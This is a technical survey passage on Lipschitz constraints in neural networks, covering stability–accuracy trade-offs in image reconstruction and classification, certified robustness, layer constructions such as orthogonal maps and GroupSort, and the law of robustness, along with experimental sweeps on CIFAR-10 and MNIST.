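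| Method | η | C at noise 0.025 | Largest error at noise 0.025 | at 0.060 | at 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on true images | 14.1 | 0.090 | 14.7 | 20.8 | 41.0 |
| The same with the stabiliser | 16.5 | 0.070 | 17.0 | 19.8 | 36.4 |
| Tikhonov regularisation | 21.1 | 0.061 | 21.5 | 23.4 | 30.1 |
| Network trained to imitate Tikhonov | 21.7 | 0.027 | 21.9 | 22.8 | 28.9 |
| The same with the stabiliser | 23.8 | 0.015 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 29.3 |

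At noise 0.025, the more stable a method is, the larger its error. The most stable method has a stability constant one sixth that of the network in the first row, but the noise has a norm of only about 6.4, so nearly all of every method's error is nominal error. The stability constant outweighs the differences in nominal error only at noise 0.125, where the norm is about 32 and the network in the first row has the largest error.

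These constants come from the worst of 20 random noise draws on each test set. An attacker who chose the perturbation could do more damage, so the true stability constants, which cover any noise of a given length, may be considerably larger.

### Images with almost the same measurements

Blurring weakens fine detail but in principle keeps some trace of it, while other instruments lose part of the image altogether. To shorten an MRI scan, for instance, operators record fewer measurements than the image has pixels. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image with 65,536 pixels and a scan with 16,384 measurements. This leaves 49,152 independent ways to change the image without changing any measurement. The set of all such changes is called the kernel of A.

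If two images differ by such a change, their measurements are identical and every method returns the same output for both. It must then be wrong about one of them by at least half the distance between them, whatever its Lipschitz constant. If the measurements differ very slightly, a method can in principle recover both images, but only by being unstable. Suppose that the measurements of x and x′ differ by at most η and that a method recovers each image with an error below η. Gottschling and colleagues prove that the method's Lipschitz constant near those measurements is then at least

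‖x − x′‖/η − 2.

This bound is also K − 2η/ε, with ε = η. For two images 10 apart, L must be at least 8 if η = 1, at least 98 if η = 0.1 and at least 998 if η = 0.01. The result applies to every continuous method, with or without a neural network. Even one such pair in a training set will therefore make a network unstable if training brings the error on both images close to zero.

A method is also unstable if it recovers x well but returns something far from x when given the almost identical measurements of x′, because its output then changes a lot in response to a small change in the measurements. Poor accuracy therefore makes stability possible but does not ensure it.

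Gottschling and colleagues illustrate the trade-off by training a reconstruction network three times on the same images, with no noise, a little noise and a lot of noise in the measurements. The network trained without noise was the most accurate on clean measurements and the least stable under worst-case noise, and the reverse was true of the one trained with a lot of noise. Adding noise in training is a simple way to trade accuracy for stability, but they stress that the best compromise is generally hard to find.

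They also argue that harmful perturbations are not rare. Each one sits inside a small ball of others that do similar damage, so random noise has a nonzero probability of landing in the ball, though that probability could be tiny. The theorem makes failure likely only for noise whose mean already points towards the harmful perturbation. One of their two demonstrations uses such noise, with a mean built from the worst-case perturbations of a different image. The other is more worrying in practice, because ordinary zero-mean noise led an MRI network to remove a real feature from the image.

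All these results need a suitable pair among the images of interest. If all such images have well-separated measurements, K is moderate and a method can be both accurate and stable. Sparse reconstruction theory, which assumes that a few well-chosen patterns can describe each image, gives conditions on A under which this is true. The gap between measurements then plays the same role as class separation for a classifier.

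Without such a gap, a limit on L can erase real detail, as the review *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees* (2022) points out.

If the Lipschitz constant L is small, the output hardly responds to small changes in the object. Suppose a small lesion changes an image by 5 but its measurements by only 0.01. A method with L = 10 can then change its output by at most 0.1, so the lesion is almost invisible in the output.

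### Stable reconstructions can still be false

A method can also make the reverse error and add a detail that is not there, which researchers in this field call a hallucination. *Parseval Convolution Operators and Neural Networks* (2024) argues that reconstruction algorithms built on non-expansive denoisers, which have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, are intrinsically protected against hallucinations by their stability.

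A theorem by Gottschling and colleagues shows that the protection is incomplete. Suppose a method with Lipschitz constant L recovers an image x with an added detail to within δ, and the detail's measurements have length at most δ. If the method instead receives the measurements of x alone, plus noise of length at most δ, its input changes by at most 2δ and its output by at most 2Lδ. The output therefore lies within (1 + 2L)δ of the image with the detail, although x lacks that detail. With L = 1 and δ = 0.01, the method reproduces the false detail to within 0.03. A smaller L tightens this bound and so guarantees a closer reproduction of the false detail.

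Gottschling and colleagues produced the effect deliberately. They added two details to a brain image, a Mickey Mouse figure that lay in the kernel of A and a thumb that changed the measurements considerably, and trained a network to recover the resulting image. When the network was given the measurements of the brain image without either detail, its output contained the mouse but not the thumb. The claim about non-expansive denoisers is correct only in that stability rules out hallucinations that appear and vanish with slight noise. Stability does not prevent a network from hallucinating details that barely affect the measurements.

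*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., May 2026) extended this theory to nonlinear instruments and to methods that return several candidate images, as many generative models do. Its central object is the feasible set, which contains every realistic image that could have produced a given measurement, allowing for noise. If two images in this set are a distance D apart, any single answer is at least D/2 from one of them.

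Iagaru and colleagues prove that a method that returns only realistic images that fit the measurements cannot transfer a false detail larger than the widest feasible set. They also prove that a method whose output varies too little with the noise will inevitably transfer some details that are small relative to the width of the feasible set, so too much stability is itself a cause of hallucination. They give algorithms that estimate these widths from sample images without knowing the true image behind a measurement, and apply them to MRI and satellite pictures. The estimates converge to the true widths only under suitable assumptions about the samples, so a poor sample could miss a plausible alternative.

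The problem also occurs in clinics. Iagaru and colleagues cite an evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning method for faster MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts.

### From a few errors to many nearby ones

In classification, a small nominal error has a different consequence. Suppose that the inputs of one class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, and that a classifier mislabels a share μ of them. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, the share of the class that the classifier mislabels or that lies within ε of an error is at least

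Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

This lower bound on the robust error for that class holds however the errors are arranged. The arrangement that leaves the most inputs safe puts all the errors beyond a flat boundary. If μ is 1%, that boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the class. An attacker with ε = σ can then make the network misclassify every input more than 1.33 standard deviations out in that direction, which is about 9% of the class. With ε = 2σ, the figure is 37%.

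A perturbation of 2σ is small in a space with many dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, two random inputs of the class are typically about 78σ apart. To keep the robust error at 1% against perturbations of 2σ, the classifier can mislabel at most about 8 inputs in a million.

Lowering the nominal error relaxes this bound, so unlike the regression bound, it does not imply a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It does rule out a strong guarantee for most inputs when the classifier still makes a modest share of errors.

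### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, tested this reasoning on artificial data. One class consists of points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the other of points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. On the unit sphere, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions, so the sphere behaves much like a normal distribution with that σ. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

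Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

In 500 dimensions, this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. For comparison, two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart.

They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million test points, but an attack that moved points only along the sphere, so that their true class never changed, found errors at an average distance of 0.18. They then trained 60 networks with three architectures and training sets of different sizes. Wherever errors were common enough to measure, the distance to the nearest one was close to the theoretical maximum. So for the share of errors they made, these networks were about as robust as any classifier could be.

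An error at a distance of 0.18 lies just beyond the best possible guarantee for every point, which is 0.15, half the 0.3 gap between the spheres. For the average distance to an error along the inner sphere to reach even 0.15, the share of that sphere that is misclassified has to fall below about 0.04%, so a test accuracy that would be excellent on photographs is too low for the guarantee that these data allow.

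The spheres are also data on which a network can be both accurate and robust. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. This network is perfectly accurate if each of its 500 coefficients lies between 0.59 and 1. With 50 million training points, every coefficient ended up in that range and no adversarial examples remained. With one million, the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of its coefficients were outside it. Errors in different directions cancelled out for a typical input, but an attacker could look for directions in which they did not.

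When Gilmer and colleagues set all the coefficients correctly and then continued ordinary training, adversarial examples still appeared within 1,000 steps. The average loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose quickly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to solve the problem, using the distances between data points. Points on the inner sphere are closer to one another than points on the outer sphere are, and a classifier built on this difference is almost perfect, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data.

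Even a measured error rate of zero does not by itself ensure robustness. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) construct distributions with a gap between the classes on which a network labels all training and test data correctly, yet tiny perturbations change its prediction on nearly half of the data. Another network with the same architecture and weights arbitrarily close to the first network's is both accurate and robust. The first network fails because its decision boundary passes through data points.

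Bastounis and colleagues add that forcing the Lipschitz constant L to be small does not fix this problem, since one can shrink the scores without moving the decision boundary. They are right about L alone, but the failure would still be visible in a certified radius, because the margin is zero on the boundary.

### Noise, and why photographs may escape the bound

The distribution of photographs is unknown, but adding Gaussian noise to any photograph produces normally distributed copies, to which the isoperimetric bound applies exactly. Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and that a network mislabels 1% of the copies. At least half of the copies then lie within 0.23 of an image that the network mislabels, although the noise typically moves a copy about 5.5 from the original photograph.

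This suggests that errors under random noise and errors under attack have a common source. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) present empirical and theoretical evidence for this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They conclude that progress on one problem should accompany progress on the other, and recommend testing defences on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur.

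The bound is less informative about the original photograph than about its noisy copies. If the decision boundary nearby is roughly flat, the photograph is also about 0.23 from an error. But a network could instead mislabel only the 1% of copies farthest from the photograph, which are about 5.7 or more away, and the photograph would then be far from any error. The bound alone doesn't show which case a real network is closer to.

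For photographs without added noise, the bound may be much weaker than the example with equal spread suggests. Neighbouring pixels vary together, so photographs differ far more in some directions than in others. For a normal distribution with unequal spread, the σ in the bound is the largest standard deviation in any direction. Suppose overall brightness varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.1. Changing all 3,072 values together by 0.1 moves an image a distance of 5.5, so σ is at least 5.5. An error share of 1% then forces a robust error of only about 1.07% at ε = 36/255.

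Photographs may also fall into separate clusters, unlike samples from a normal distribution. If a class consists of 100 equally common clusters more than ε apart, a classifier can mislabel one whole cluster and nothing else, so its nominal and robust errors are both 1%. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves bounds for images with pixel values between 0 and 1 without assuming a normal distribution, but the bounds require each class to take up enough of the space. Real classes may take up too little, because random pixel values practically never look like a photograph.

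Existing networks would not be robust even if the bound allowed it. The ordinary ResNet-18 described earlier failed on almost every CIFAR-10 test image under attack at ε = 0.5. With σ = 5.5 and that network's nominal error of about 7%, the bound would require a robust error of only about 8%. If photographs are spread out as unevenly as in the brightness example, this geometry explains very little of the network's failure.

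## How the constraint is built in, and what it lets a network represent

A constrained network may lose accuracy because no function is both accurate and stable on the data, or because such a function exists but the network's layers cannot express it. Better layers can remove the loss only in the second case, so it is useful to know exactly which functions each construction excludes.

### Dividing the scores by L

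Rescaling the scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so the constraint excludes no decision boundary. Béthune and colleagues illustrated this by training a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with random labels in place of the real ones. The network reached 99.96% accuracy, so the constraint did not stop it from memorising the labels. Accuracy does not measure the margins, which may have been tiny.

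In practice, L is unknown, so a designer has to divide by the product bound P instead. This makes the margins, and therefore the certified radii, smaller than necessary by a factor of P/L. In the earlier two-layer example, where P is 4 and L is 1, every certified radius would be a quarter of what it could be. A poor construction therefore reduces the certified radii, but it lowers clean accuracy only when training requires a certain radius or when the loss depends on the size of the scores, as the usual losses do.

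### Penalties

The simplest way to impose the constraint is to add a penalty to the training loss. In Parseval networks, an early design by Cisse and colleagues, the penalty for each weight matrix W is the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. It is zero when the columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A square matrix with this property is orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every vector and all its singular values equal 1. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty turns each singular value s into (3s − s³)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 over four steps. But the matrices end up only close to orthogonal, because the classification loss also changes the weights and only a few such steps are practical per training update.

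One can still certify a network trained this way by computing its layers' actual norms, as Huster and colleagues did. That is not possible if the penalty is computed only on sampled inputs. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalizes a network whenever it stretches the distance between a training input and a random neighbour by more than a chosen factor. On MNIST, with a penalty weight of 1, the chosen factor was 0.032 but the average stretch was 0.049. The paper accordingly claims no certified radius and reports only robustness against attacks. With a weight of 100, the network lost 46 points of clean accuracy on Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet) and 11 points on CIFAR-10, but only 0.4 on MNIST.

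### Maps from free parameters

A map removes the contest between penalty and loss. The optimiser adjusts a free matrix θ, and the layer multiplies its input by W = Φ(θ), where Φ returns a matrix of norm at most 1 whatever θ is. The Cayley map is one example:

A = θ − θᵀ, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Let θ have the rows (2, 0.7) and (0.2, −1). Then A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and the inverse of I + A has the rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8). Multiplying it from the left by I − A, whose rows are (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), gives a W with the rows

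(0.6, −0.8)
(0.8, 0.6).

Both columns have length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their inner product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so W is orthogonal. It rotates the plane by about 53 degrees. For example, it sends (3, 4) to (−1.4, 4.8), and both vectors have length 5. In general, W is orthogonal whenever Aᵀ = −A, because WᵀW then equals (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. The two middle factors commute, so the product is I.

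The matrix exponential exp(A) is orthogonal for the same antisymmetric A. In this example it rotates the plane by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. AOL (almost-orthogonal layers) needs neither an inverse nor an exponential. It divides each column of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of θᵀθ. If θ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), these sums are 2 and 3, and W has the rows (0.71, 0.58) and (0, 0.58). Its singular values are 1 and 0.41. This W never lengthens a vector, but it shortens some by more than half, and a later layer of norm 1 cannot restore the lost length. In practice the loss may be small, because *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) cites experiments in which AOL layers became nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

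Convolutions, the layers that slide a small filter over an image, are harder to constrain. A Fourier transform splits a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into one small matrix per frequency, and the Cayley map can then constrain each matrix separately. The network must compute the transform and its inverse at every such layer, even after training. AOL constrains the filter directly, so one can compute the constrained filter once and store it.

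### An optimiser that stays on the orthogonal matrices

Hu and colleagues do without the map and start with orthogonal weight matrices. An ordinary gradient step would make them non-orthogonal, so the optimiser keeps only the part of the gradient tangent to the set of orthogonal matrices, turns it into a small antisymmetric matrix A, and replaces each weight matrix W with W·exp(A). Because exp(A) is orthogonal and a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, W stays orthogonal after every step.

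Computing an exact exponential at every step is slow. Since the steps of a large network are small, Hu and colleagues use I + A + A²/2 when the entries of A are tiny, and add more terms when they are larger. The small errors accumulate. For a 2 × 2 matrix A with off-diagonal entries ±0.035, the shortened formula lengthens every vector by about two parts in ten million per step, or almost 2% after 100,000 steps. The optimiser therefore replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per epoch (one pass through the training data).

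This method has no direct counterpart for convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. Their network therefore uses no convolutions. It shifts part of the features by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix channels.

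### ReLU and the absolute value

With orthogonal weights, the linear layers waste nothing, so any remaining slack comes from the activation function. The absolute value |x| shows how much ReLU can waste. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it is 1-Lipschitz. Suppose that a ReLU network with one hidden layer represents it:

|x| = v₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + vₖ·ReLU(wₖx + bₖ) + constant,

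where the vectors w and v both have length at most 1. Far to the right, only the units with positive wᵢ respond to changes in x, and their products vᵢwᵢ must add up to the slope of 1. Far to the left, only the units with negative wᵢ respond, and their products must add up to −1. The absolute values of all these products therefore sum to at least 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, they sum to at most the length of v times the length of w, which is at most 1. So no such network exists.

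The largest multiple of |x| that a ReLU network with a product bound of 1 can represent is |x|/2. Written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the absolute value has a product bound of √2 · √2 = 2, and halving the output brings this down to 1. A classifier built on |x|/2 would make the same decisions as one built on |x|, but with half the certified radius. Each absolute value computed this way doubles the product bound, so a network that applies ten in sequence has a bound of 1,024, although its true Lipschitz constant is still 1.

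Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, prove a general version. Suppose that every weight matrix has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1 and that the activation function is 1-Lipschitz, never decreases and acts on each entry separately. If the network's gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. With ReLU, for example, backpropagation sets the gradient entries of inactive units to zero, and multiplying by matrices of norm at most 1 cannot restore the lost norm. Every unit that receives a nonzero gradient must therefore be active, and a ReLU network in which these units are always active is linear.

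For layers measured in ℓ∞, Huster and colleagues had already shown that the factor of 2 for the absolute value cannot be avoided at any depth. They also showed that the product bound must grow without limit for a network to keep following the oscillations of the sine function, even though sine is 1-Lipschitz.

The restriction is visible in trained networks. Anil and colleagues trained networks to form a high-dimensional cone of slope 1, with a perfect cone scoring 1. In 512 dimensions, a three-layer ReLU network scored 0.46 and a seven-layer one only 0.49. On MNIST, where the task does not require a slope of 1 everywhere, they capped a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant at 10 and observed slopes closer to 8. Up to about 10% of its units were active on every input and so added no nonlinear processing.

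### Sorting instead of cutting off

Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the entries of a layer into groups and sorts each group. When the groups have two entries, GroupSort is called MaxMin and turns a pair (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only rearranges the entries, so no part of the gradient disappears.

Sorting lets a network compute the absolute value within the constraint. The first linear step maps x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which sorting turns into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The second linear step subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2, giving |x|. Both linear steps have norm 1. On the cone task in 512 dimensions, a seven-layer MaxMin network scored 0.88, while networks that sort the whole layer scored 1.00 even with three layers, although full sorting is often harder to train.

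Anil and colleagues also prove that such networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof uses a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Under this variant, a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all the others if it contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members and can match any two values at any two points that the Lipschitz condition allows. Placing two networks side by side and sorting their outputs gives the maximum and minimum, and a linear function can match the two values.

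The theorem covers ℓ2 distances between inputs, but it requires each row of the first weight matrix to have an ℓ2 norm of at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of later matrices to sum to at most 1. In practice, designers usually limit each matrix's largest singular value instead. The proof then fails at the step that places two networks side by side, because stacking two matrices with largest singular value 1 can produce one with largest singular value √2. Anil and colleagues left this case open, though they noted that in experiments they had found no Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate.

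### What residual layers add

One might conclude that ReLU is unsuitable for Lipschitz networks. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, show that it is unsuitable only in a plain stack of layers. They study residual layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it:

x − τ·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖².

Layers of this form are 1-Lipschitz because of the differential equation they are derived from. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, τ = 2, b = 0 and the single row W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), the layer adds ReLU(x₂ − x₁) to the first entry and subtracts it from the second. It therefore computes MaxMin using ReLU, mapping (3, 5) to (5, 3) and leaving (5, 3) unchanged.

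From this, Murari and colleagues derive two theorems for functions with a single output. The first states that networks of such layers, with unrestricted width and depth, can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. It doesn't limit the norm of the first linear layer but assumes that the whole network is 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce during training. The theorem doesn't cover existing implementations, which limit that layer's norm to 1.

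The second theorem puts an explicit limit on every layer and needs a width of only d + 3, where d is the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10 that is 3,075. The construction uses the fact that every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of linear functions. The network carries a copy of the input from layer to layer, computes one linear function at a time, and uses the three extra entries to keep track of the current minimum and the largest minimum so far. It represents any 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function exactly. The number of layers grows with the number of linear pieces, and the theorem sets no limit on the depth. It also doesn't show that training would find the weights.

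In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace each entry x with the pair (cos x, sin x). The pair moves at speed exactly 1 as x changes so, like sorting, this keeps slopes from disappearing. It also removes a source of looseness in the Lipschitz bound that remains even with semidefinite programming. In an ordinary network, the constants that a layer adds (its biases) determine whether the steep parts of different units coincide or cancel, so bounds computed from the weights alone must allow for the worst case. With cosines and sines, one can absorb the biases into the weights, so that the norm reflects them. Kuang and colleagues report lower classification losses than with AOL and three other constructions at most of the Lipschitz bounds they tried.

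### Several scores instead of one

The approximation theorems above concern functions with one output, but a CIFAR-10 classifier produces ten scores. Anil and colleagues extend their theorem to several outputs when both inputs and outputs are measured in ℓ∞. Brau and colleagues list the question as open for ℓ2, the norm used in most image certificates. Murari and colleagues prove that residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but the approximating networks may have a Lipschitz constant above 1.

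Approximating each score with a 1-Lipschitz function does not make the scores jointly 1-Lipschitz. If each of ten scores is 1-Lipschitz, the vector of all ten can have a Lipschitz constant of up to √10, or about 3.2. This bound follows from a general inequality that *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) applies to sorting networks. Using √10 as the constant in the certificate would shrink the certified radius by more than half.

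A classifier can avoid that waste because its prediction depends only on differences between two scores. The simpler certified radius m/(2L) requires only that each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, so 1-Lipschitz scores give a radius of m/2 for any number of classes. For example, the classifier of Yang and colleagues scores each class by its distance from the input. Each distance is a 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, so the proven theorems cover it. On data with a gap of c between the classes, the resulting radius is at least c/2, which is the best possible guarantee. The open question about several outputs therefore does not imply an unavoidable loss when classifying separated data. It matters more for regression and image reconstruction, which use the whole output.

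### Why attention has no finite constant

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, rely on attention, which none of these constructions covers. An attention layer replaces each element of a sequence with a weighted average of all elements. The weights depend on products of the elements with one another, so the layer's slope has no upper limit.

Three numbers are enough to show it. Let the sequence be (q, R, −R), and let the weight of each element in the new value of q be proportional to the exponential of its product with q. At q = 0 all three weights are equal and the average is 0. If q increases slightly, the weight of R grows and that of −R shrinks, both at a rate proportional to R, and each weight multiplies a number of size R. The slope of the output with respect to q is therefore

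(1 + 2R²)/3,

which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. No finite L covers every R. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves the general result.

If the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, attention's Lipschitz constant is finite, but it may still be too large for a useful certificate. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) cites a theorem showing that the constant also grows with the square root of the sequence length. Replacing the dot products with negative squared distances makes attention Lipschitz for all inputs, though the known ℓ2 bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the length. Another approach keeps the dot products and controls the inputs. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that a suitably scaled attention layer is 1-Lipschitz if all its inputs have unit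 norm. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Even a family of networks that can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function may need to be very large to do so. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit on the size. Suppose that a model with p parameters fits n training examples with d input dimensions, that the labels contain random noise, and that the model's squared training error is clearly below the variance of that noise. Then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

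√(nd/p).

When the input dimension d is large, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs. This is the isoperimetry in the title, and it holds, for example, for points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. If labels of 1 or −1 are assigned at random, the probability that the function matches a label is therefore about exp(−d/L²) when that label is the value it takes less often, and the probability that it matches n such labels is about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so we can expect one of them to fit the labels only if p is at least nd/L². Rearranging this inequality gives the law.

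The law is nearly tight. If the inputs are at least 1 apart, a sum of bumps, like the cones described earlier, fits any labels with an L that does not grow with n or d. The sum uses d + 1 parameters per example, so n(d + 1) parameters are enough.

For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. But photographs do not vary independently in all 3,072 directions, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. The table shows √(nd/p) for CIFAR-10 with the full dimension and, as an illustration, with an effective dimension of 40.

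| Parameters p | Lower limit on L with d = 3,072 | with d = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.45 |
| 100 million | 1.2 | 0.14 |
| 1 billion | 0.39 | 0.04 |

The law permits L = 1 only if a network has at least about 154 million parameters when the full dimension is used, or 2 million when the dimension is taken to be 40. The same uncertainty about dimension affects Bubeck and Sellke's best-known prediction, that robust ImageNet models need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. They assume an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values. With the estimate of 40 that they also cite, the figure for their 14 million images drops to about 560 million, a size that robustly trained networks had already reached. They describe this part of their paper as highly speculative.

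Units matter as much as the dimension. The law in this form assumes inputs of length about 1, but a uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has length 28 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Shrinking the images by a factor of 28 multiplies every Lipschitz constant by 28, so a limit of 3.9 for a network with 10 million parameters becomes 0.14 in ordinary pixel units. If the scores at the training images are 1 and −1, a constant of 0.14 allows certified radii of about 7, far above 0.42, the largest radius commonly used. The conversion is rough because photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and data confined to a smaller region would behave as if they had more dimensions. But the formula alone does not show that networks of ordinary size are too small for the usual certificates.

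The law also assumes that the weights are not astronomically large. Bubeck and Sellke show that it can fail for three-layer networks without this assumption. The two-layer case remained open and is the subject of *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026). The law concerns regression with squared error, although Bubeck and Sellke extend it to other smooth losses. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need surplus parameters too.

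Of the law's assumptions, the one about label noise most limits its relevance to clean accuracy. Without noise, a small smooth model might fit the labels perfectly, and no lower limit of this kind could hold. With noise, the law applies only to models that fit part of it, and fitting noise does not improve accuracy on new inputs. The law does not apply to a model that stops training at the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke point to experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. So the law gives a reason why small networks cannot memorise noisy labels smoothly, but it does not imply that a Lipschitz constraint must lower clean test accuracy.

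## Experiments that change only the strength of the constraint

The most direct way to measure the effect of a Lipschitz constraint is to train one network several times with different limits on L. Chiron and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a constrained version of ResNet-18. The network has orthogonal convolutions and sorts pairs of entries instead of applying ReLU. Each of its 18 layers may stretch distances by a factor of at most L^(1/18), which is 1.21 for L = 32. The constrained networks all trained for about 2,200 epochs with the same optimiser and loss. Each figure in the table is the mean of three runs.

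| Limit on L | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy at ε = 0.5 | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |

The network with L = 1 scores lower than the one with L = 4 on all three measures, by 15 points of clean accuracy, 4 of attacked accuracy and 6 of CRA. The trade-off therefore begins somewhere between L = 1 and L = 16. Beyond that, each point of clean accuracy gained comes with a steadily larger loss of CRA. Raising L from 4 to 16 increases clean accuracy by 7.3 points and lowers CRA by 14.9, whereas raising it from 32 to 128 increases clean accuracy by 1.8 points and lowers CRA by 30.1.

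However, the fall in CRA overstates the loss of robustness. At L = 128, about a third of the test images withstood strong attacks at ε = 0.5, but fewer than 1% were certified, even at a radius less than a third as large. Unless the attacks missed many harmful perturbations, most of that gap exists because the certificates underestimate robustness.

The unconstrained ResNet-18 in the same study had a clean accuracy of 92.95%, 4.4 points higher than the network with L = 128. This difference has several possible causes, because the unconstrained network also used ordinary convolutions and normalisation layers and was trained for only 100 epochs. Only the comparisons within the table isolate the effect of the limit on L.

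### The best limit depends on the perturbation size

*LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller sweep on MNIST, using a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Its method builds convolutions that satisfy a tighter bound than the product of layer norms.

| Limit on L | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 | Attacked accuracy at ε = 2 |
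|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 94.3% | 92.6% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 66.1% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 49.6% |

The best limit L is 4 for a radius of 36/255, 2 for the two larger radii, and 1 for attacks of size 2, so the best L depends on ε. At 36/255, relaxing the limit raises both clean accuracy and CRA throughout this range, so there is no trade-off between them.

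An unconstrained network with the same layout reached a measured slope of at least 222 but was only 0.1 points more accurate than the network with L = 4, so nearly all of that steepness was unnecessary for accuracy. Under attack at ε = 2, the unconstrained network kept an accuracy of 61.9%, more than the network with L = 4. This may only mean that the attack failed, because it follows the gradient of the loss, which almost vanishes when the scores are far apart.

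The same limit can lower clean accuracy much more in one network than in another. In a second layout, which shrinks the image by averaging neighbouring values, L = 1 lowered clean accuracy from 99.3% to 91.7%, a drop of 7.6 points compared with 2.4 in the first layout.

### How cross-entropy causes underfitting

Both sweeps used a training loss that depends on the size of the scores. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, converts the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. With two classes and a margin of m, it is

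log(1 + e^(−m)).

The loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, so training favors larger score differences than a network with a small L can produce. The size of the loss's slope, 1/(1 + e^m), measures how strongly training pushes to widen an image's margin.

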